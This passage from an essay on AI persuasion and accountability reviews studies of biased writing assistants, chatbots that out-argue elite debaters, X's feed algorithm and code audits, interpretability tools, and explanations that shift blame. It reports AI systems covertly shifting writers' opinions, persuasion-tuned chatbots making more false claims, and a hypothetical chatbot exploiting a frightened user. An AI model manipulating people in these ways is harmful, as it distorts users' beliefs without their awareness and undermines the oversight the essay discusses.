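The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks beforehand, then asked them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some participants in advance that the assistant was biased, and told others right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinions. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). Most people who saw the biased suggestions thought they were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Warnings did help in Vicente and Matute's medical experiments, so they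 may work better when the task has a right answer. Williams-Ceci thinks a warning might still work if it appeared beside each suggestion. Naaman's team measured only short-term effects.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence works. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The assistant made a suggestion whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then spent much of their effort deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion, and built on ideas it had started. The finished essay was more likely to cover a topic if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for directly copied text. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

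That feeling is a problem for any rule that relies on the power to override. The nurse can change any text the agency's software recommends, so she may conclude that the software has not influenced her. But if it always shows her a frightening text first, she starts by asking whether that text is too frightening, when she might otherwise have asked what the patient needs to know.

### Approving words in one's own name

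Deciding what counts as an error should be easier when people review a statement of their own opinion. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with 1,501 British adults in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). Each participant wrote paragraphs about political proposals. A language model then wrote its own version from the person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their full paragraph, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their view.

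People edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were small. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. Other people rated both versions without knowing which involved AI. On a 100-point scale, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The writers approved these paragraphs even though most said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

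A shift of 4.5 points is hard to spot in one paragraph, and writers may reasonably accept it in exchange for clearer prose. But across thousands of posts, it would make the public look more divided than it is. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such distortions did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the distortion either. Using specially trained software to choose among several drafts did reduce it, but people liked the resulting text less, so companies that sell writing tools have a reason not to do it.

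These results make it harder to defend cyborg propaganda on the grounds that each supporter approved the post. A supporter may sincerely endorse a text that makes her sound angrier or more certain than she is. She can still be held accountable for publishing it, but her approval is poor evidence that she would have said the same thing herself.

None of these experiments tested people whose job is to check messages for someone else. Such reviewers might resist influence better, because they read critically and have no stake in the essay. But they would also read far more one-sided text than anyone did in these studies, and nobody has shown how reading hundreds of messages a day would affect their opinions.

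### Persuasion at human speed

Review also slows a system down, and speed may account for much of AI's persuasiveness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

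The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. They led ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI gave nearly 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

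The researchers then tried to close the gap. They coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours, using a tool that showed how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have written instead. They also limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The table compares groups within each experiment, so its gap for the uncoached debaters is slightly larger than the overall figure of 4.6.

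| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied. The main reason seems to be the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and groups that made more claims changed more minds. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, since their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

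The study suggests that review would make the AI less persuasive, though this is an inference because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test reviewers. At 240 words a minute, one of the unrestricted AI's messages takes about 74 seconds to read. A reviewer who had to approve each reply would therefore slow the AI almost to the debaters' pace just by reading it. Checking 37 claims would take far longer, so a careful operator would probably have to shorten the messages too. The result would be close to the restricted AI, which was no better than a well-coached human, and the operator would also be paying a person to supervise every conversation. An operator who wants to win arguments therefore has a commercial reason to drop the review or make it perfunctory.

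The researchers restricted length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the advantage. If the advantage comes mostly from the number of claims, a reviewer who approved long messages after a delay might leave much of it intact. Software could also check claims before a message is sent, as the researchers' software did afterwards. This would cause less delay than human review, but someone would have to be accountable for what the software missed.

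An operator might lose less from careful review than the immediate results suggest. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over human persuaders had fallen to 1.5. The participants were also paid volunteers who typed to strangers for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot. But even a small advantage could tempt an operator to drop its reviewers if competitors dropped theirs, so a rule that bound all operators would be easier to keep than a voluntary promise.

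### The time it takes to read everything

Suppose the health agency expands its campaign and a language model writes a separate text for each of 200,000 people. If a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each one, the total is

200,000 × 15 seconds = 3,000,000 seconds ≈ 833 hours.

That is about 21 weeks of full-time work for one person. The agency would need 104 reviewers to finish in one eight-hour day. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute can read 60 words in 15 seconds, with no time left to check a statistic or think about the recipient. Messages as long as those of the unrestricted AI would take over 4,000 hours just to read.

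A large agency could find 833 hours for review, but it might use them better by checking only a sample of the texts in depth. Reviewers who took five minutes over each of 3,000 randomly chosen texts would need 250 hours and could check the facts properly. If they found no false claims, the highest plausible rate by the statisticians' rule of three would be 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is about 200 texts in the whole campaign. The agency could use the other 583 hours to read complaints, compare the texts that different groups received and examine the instructions given to the model.

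The agency might still have a nurse check every text to recently bereaved patients, since a sample could miss a cruel one. The software can write the texts in advance, so the agency could do all this before anyone received a message. A chatbot writes each reply during the conversation, so an operator that relies on samples will find a false claim only after someone has read it.

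## Can a change in belief be traced to an opaque system and explained?

The health agency's reviewers could read every text and know what the agency had told people, but not what people came to believe as a result. To hold the agency accountable for a change in belief, a committee would need evidence that the texts caused the change and some explanation of how. Researchers can get that evidence without looking inside the model, by comparing people who saw its texts with people who didn't. Explaining the change is harder because it can depend on both the model's inner workings and the audience.

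### The X feed experiment

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence so far that a feed in actual use changed political opinions. X took no part in the study. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each user to either the "For you" feed, which X's algorithm selects and orders, or the chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. They paid users to keep the assigned setting for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

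The experiment switched the algorithm on for about half of the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed, and off for about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in percentage points, which may differ slightly from the differences between the shares because of rounding.

| Measure | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Effect of switching on (95% confidence interval) | Effect of switching off |
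|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities matched those of Republicans, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Expressed negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |

None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant. Some of the confidence intervals for switching on come close to zero, so those effects could be much smaller than estimated. But a combined index of all the questions on policy and current news also moved in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations, and a shift at least that large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. The researchers detected no change in which party people supported, or in how much more warmly they felt towards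 one party than the other.

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal ones. It showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps to explain why switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back, because long-term users had already chosen to follow accounts the algorithm had shown them and kept following those accounts.

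This explanation is plausible, but the experiment never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they might react differently to the same posts than other users would. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences, but they could not adjust for personality. The shift seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

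### Why Meta's experiment found no effect

In an earlier experiment during the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to replace users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

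The Meta experiment only switched the feed algorithm off, and switching it off on X had no detectable effect either, so the two studies agree where they tested the same change. The Meta result alone suggests that feed algorithms have little political influence, but removing an algorithm from people who have used it for years only tests whether its influence is easy to undo. Such a test would not support a company's claim that its algorithm had not changed their views in the first place.

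The studies also differ in platform and year, and either could explain part of the contrast. Platforms can change their algorithms during a study without telling anyone. The X results apply to the feed as it was in summer 2023, and X has since rebuilt the system behind it.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Laboratory studies can isolate a message's effect more cleanly than this, and the June 2026 study in which chatbots out-argued champion debaters found large effects. In late 2026 researchers were still disputing how far such results apply outside the laboratory. There are good reasons for doubt, since participants are paid to read to the end, while voters can close the window and also hear from the other side. In a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect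 of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

However, campaign leaflets may be a poor guide to feeds and chatbots, which people open by choice, often every day. Gauthier and colleagues cite field studies that did find effects. In one, people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. In another, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's X feeds, which affected how those users felt about the opposing party. A third study, in which people gave up Facebook before the 2020 election, found a fall in self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

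Part of the dispute is about what researchers measure. On X, opinions about particular policies and news stories changed within weeks, but party loyalty did not. Because votes depend heavily on party loyalty, accusing a feed of changing an election requires much stronger evidence than accusing it of changing what people think about an investigation. Laboratory results show only what a system can do, so an investigator who wants to show what a deployed system did needs an experiment on that system or records of its use.

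### Evidence about a population and evidence about one person

Suppose an American who switched to the algorithmic feed that summer came to regard the Trump investigations as unacceptable, and now blames X. In the experiment, 25.2% of the people who switched held that view, but 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed held it too. If the algorithm pushed nobody in the opposite direction, the share of believers who would not have held the view without it is

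(25.2 − 19.6) / 25.2 ≈ 22%.

So the chance that the feed made the difference for this person is about 20%. Even at the top of the confidence interval, it is only about 34%. In many civil cases, a claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. To reach that, the algorithm would have had to more than double the share of people who held the view.

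The 22% also assumes that nobody moved the other way. If the feed made some people angrier with Trump and a larger number more sympathetic, it changed more minds than the difference shows, and the chance that it caused any one believer's view is higher. The experiment can't measure how much higher, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the algorithm.

This makes compensation difficult. If a harmful belief had a measurable cost, a court could award every believer 22% of their loss. The company would then pay roughly the right total, but most of the money would go to people who would have held the belief anyway. Fines fit this kind of evidence better, because a regulator does not have to identify the people whose minds changed.

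Blame depends less on identifying a victim. A factory can be to blame for extra cases of asthma in a town even if no patient can prove that the smoke caused theirs. But the experiment alone doesn't establish that X was to blame. The tilt towards conservative posts may have been a side effect of predicting what people would engage with, and the participants chose whom to follow. A change of mind also isn't necessarily a harm, since some participants may have encountered good arguments. However, X has had good evidence that its feed could shift opinion since the study came out in February 2026, so it can no longer claim to be unaware of that possibility.

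A company that experiments on its own users has better evidence than any outsider. The health agency's 90/10 rule, for example, sends each message to about 3,333 of every 100,000 people at random. Suppose 5% of those who received the frightening text later kept a child at home, compared with 3% of those who received the reassuring one. These invented figures would mean 167 cases against 100, a difference that chance would almost never produce. They would also mean a 40% chance that any one of those 167 parents would have acted differently after the reassuring text. The father whose daughter missed a month of school still could not prove his own case, but the committee could hold the agency accountable for the campaign's overall effect, provided the agency had recorded absences as well as bookings.

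### The case for models people can read

None of this evidence explains why the system chose the messages it did. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should not have to accept that ignorance when much is at stake. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues against the common practice of building an opaque model and then adding a simpler one to explain it. If the simpler model matched the opaque one in every case, nobody would need the opaque one, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it may not know which.

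Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models are less accurate. One of her examples concerns COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case, which may use more than a hundred facts about a defendant. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. A defendant can read such rules, find that the court has miscounted his offences, and object.

Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as those used in bail and credit decisions. Feeds and chatbots work with language, images and long click histories, which short lists of rules handle much less well. It is also unclear whether ranking posts counts as a high-stakes decision, since one post rarely matters much to a reader but a slight bias in the ranking may matter across millions of readers.

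People can use a readable model, such as the health agency's simple 90/10 rule, to see and contest the organisation's choices, but not to find out why a message worked on its readers.

### What X published in 2026

X is a good test of how much an outsider can learn by reading code, because it has published more of the system behind its feed than any other large social network. When X first released code in 2023, Elon Musk said outsiders could use it to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the feed would probably show people. In 2026, X published a rewritten system in stages.

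| Release | What X added | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| January | Code that finds, filters and ranks posts, with the scoring formula | The weights in the formula, the training data and the trained model |
| May | A small trained model that outsiders can run, and code for classifying posts and placing advertisements | The full-size model |
| August | The scoring weights, more filters and a page showing some users which labels X has applied to them | The full-size model and the written instructions for a spam classifier |

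Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that in January X cited "security reasons" for leaving the scoring weights out of its released code. These weights set how much a predicted reply or like counts. One researcher told Engadget that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. John Thickstun of Cornell University called the release "redacted" and thought it gave the false impression that outsiders could use it for an audit.

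The August release addressed part of that criticism. It included the scoring weights and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report. The weights matter for accountability because they show what the feed's operators want more of. If a reply counts for much more than a like, someone at X decided that posts which start arguments should reach more people, and could have to defend that decision.

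But the weights only apply to the model's predictions, which outsiders still can't explain. The small model that X released in May has only two transformer layers, the repeated stages that process its input. X's documentation describes the production model as larger, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blogger's reading of the August code. Outsiders can study how the small model behaves, but they can't assume that the production model behaves the same way. They also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

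### Why fewer written rules leave less to read

The code that X published in 2023 explicitly favored paying subscribers. It multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone who found those two lines could ask X why it let people pay for reach.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined what happened to that preference in the version X released in September 2025, which came before the rewritten system. The multipliers had been removed or were in code that no longer ran. But the system still passed the checkmark to its ranking model, so the checkmark could raise or lower a post's score by an amount that the code did not reveal. A reader of the code therefore could not tell whether the preference had vanished or grown.

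The 2026 system goes further in this direction. X says it chose to remove manual feature engineering, which greatly simplifies its software. Relationships that programmers once wrote down are now in the numbers the model has learned. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk no longer needs to tell programmers to favour right-wing posts, because a model trained on attention learns to promote whatever provokes people. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement of the new feed, but a new experiment like the one from 2023 could test it without anyone reading the code.

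To find out what was readable in the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back through roughly 615,000 lines of code. They sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What the code reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its settings | The feed drops posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the settings X uses | How much the feed reduces the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
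| Interface only | That the system asks another program for an answer, but not how that program reaches it | Labels such as "spam" or "low quality" from X's language model, Grok |
| Opaque | Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into the feed |

The ranking models fell into the third class. In total, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, where working code depended on something X had not released. One was the set of 30 scoring weights, which all appeared as zero because X supplied the real values elsewhere. They also found 36 settings that looked like dead ends but belonged to old code no longer in use. An auditor who did not check for this could have accused X of practices it had abandoned.

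Their audit also shows that reading code can partly clear a company of suspicion. Grok could label each post as politically left, right or neutral, which looks worrying given the experiment's findings. According to a comment in the code, the label did not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicted this. But the code could also record how many posts of each kind each user saw, and they could not determine whether X used those records for advertising or anything else.

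Even with the full code, an auditor could not reliably reproduce Grok's labels, because the model might label the same post differently on a second run. X stores one label for each post, and an investigator would need that label as well as the instructions that produced it. To investigate a particular harm, they would also need the version of the system that was running that day. X's chief executive claimed in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer studied had received only two substantial updates since its first release. PPC Land reported that when Musk announced the new system in January 2026, he promised monthly releases with notes on each change.

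X's August code still contains some written rules. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, it gives a reply a score of zero if it detects coordinated spam, but it doesn't look for such spam under posts by people with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also exempts replies from accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments and officials. Somebody chose these policies, and X could be asked to justify them. The instructions that tell the language model what counts as coordinated spam were left out because, according to a note in the code, publishing them would make the system easier to game. Spammers probably would use them, but a regulator could inspect them in private. The DSA lets regulators demand an explanation of a recommender system's design and logic, and gives approved researchers access to some unpublished data.

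Bekavac and Mayer think such access could also affect liability. American and European law protect platforms from some claims over what users post, but not in the same way from claims over their own design. An experiment can show that a feed favours one side. If an audit then traced the tilt to a boost for paying accounts, the company could not attribute it to users alone.

### What researchers can explain in the aggregate

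People can learn why a system persuades by varying what it does and comparing the results, even if they cannot follow its calculations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with 19 language models under different instructions and forms of training. Information density, measured by the number of checkable claims, accounted for about 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. Tailoring messages to the individual made little difference. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

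This explanation is useful to a regulator. A developer who trains a chatbot to persuade can now expect it to pack its answers with claims, and more of those claims to be false. A rule could require the developer to check a sample of them, and could be enforced without understanding the model. But the density of claims partly reflects other things that changed with the instructions, and more than half of the variation remains unexplained. The finding also describes averages, so the committee cannot use it to explain why one father believed one text, or why the software picked that text for him.

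### The state of interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network by working out what the numbers inside it represent while it runs. Their tools have improved quickly, but outsiders have found the results hard to use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges that the company's earlier methods produced complicated outputs that trained researchers had to interpret.

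*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning that internal activity into sentences. One language model describes a snapshot of the activity in words, and a second rebuilds the snapshot from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information. In one demonstration, Anthropic's model Claude was completing a rhyming couplet, and the description showed that it had planned to end the line with "rabbit" before it got there.

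Translating a model's internal activity into words could help investigators detect manipulative persuasion. Suppose the translation showed a health chatbot describing a user as frightened and easy to push just before it recommended an expensive test. An investigator would have evidence of exploitation that the recommendation might not contain. But the translation comes from another learned model and can be mistaken, so the investigator would need to test it, for instance by changing the signs of fear in the conversation and seeing whether the recommendation changed. Only people with access to the chatbot's internals could produce such evidence, which usually means the company under investigation.

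Some researchers have also lowered their aims. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains why Nanda's team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on practical safety problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic has used its text descriptions to study Claude and make it safer, but a court should not treat such a description as conclusive evidence of why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

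### Whether explanations help people check

An explanation might still be useful if it helped reviewers catch mistakes, but experiments give only modest support for this. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

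Explanations seem to help when they make checking an answer easier than working it out. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). When a maze was hard, people who could follow the AI's reasoning accepted fewer wrong answers, because they could check the route without finding one themselves.

The nurse could use the same kind of help. If the software attached a source to each statistic in a text, she could check the statistic in seconds. An explanation that the text suited the patient because similar patients had booked after reading it might be true, but it would give her another argument for sending the text without letting her judge whether those patients had panicked.

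### How explanations can move the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations produced after a decision may draw blame away from the people who built the system. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame as a response to the reasons behind someone's conduct. A system that lists reasons for its decision appears to have reasons of its own, so people may blame it as they would a person. It may also seem more capable and deliberate than a system that gives no explanation.

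Blame can also fall on the people a system evaluates. If a bank's software tells an applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan, that explanation suggests the applicant could have changed the outcome, even if they had no way to earn more. Lima and colleagues point out that developers control what the explanation contains, so they can choose one that scapegoats the machine or the applicant.

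A note under a post in a feed that reads "because you liked similar posts" may be accurate, but it presents the feed as the user's own doing and leaves out the company's decision to reward likes. The page that X introduced in August 2026 tells people who post often whether X has labelled their accounts or posts. This helps authors who have lost reach, but it doesn't help readers who want to know why the feed showed them so much of one side.

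The evidence that explanations shift blame from a machine's makers to the machine is incomplete. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed machines for harm, including one in which they blamed an AI for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. But people in those studies blamed machines whether or not the machines' decisions were explained, so the studies don't show that explanations increase the blame. People might also blame the machine without blaming its makers any less. To test this, researchers would need to show people the same harmful decision with and without an explanation, and ask how much they blamed the machine and its makers.

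Lima and colleagues still want understandable systems and, like Rudin, prefer models that are readable from the start. They also want binding regulation to keep developers responsible. Where a readable model isn't available, the organisation can at least explain its own decisions alongside the software's. If the father asked why he got the frightening text, the agency could tell him which of his details the software had used. It should also tell him who set the 90/10 rule, and what the agency knew by then about the alarm the text was causing.
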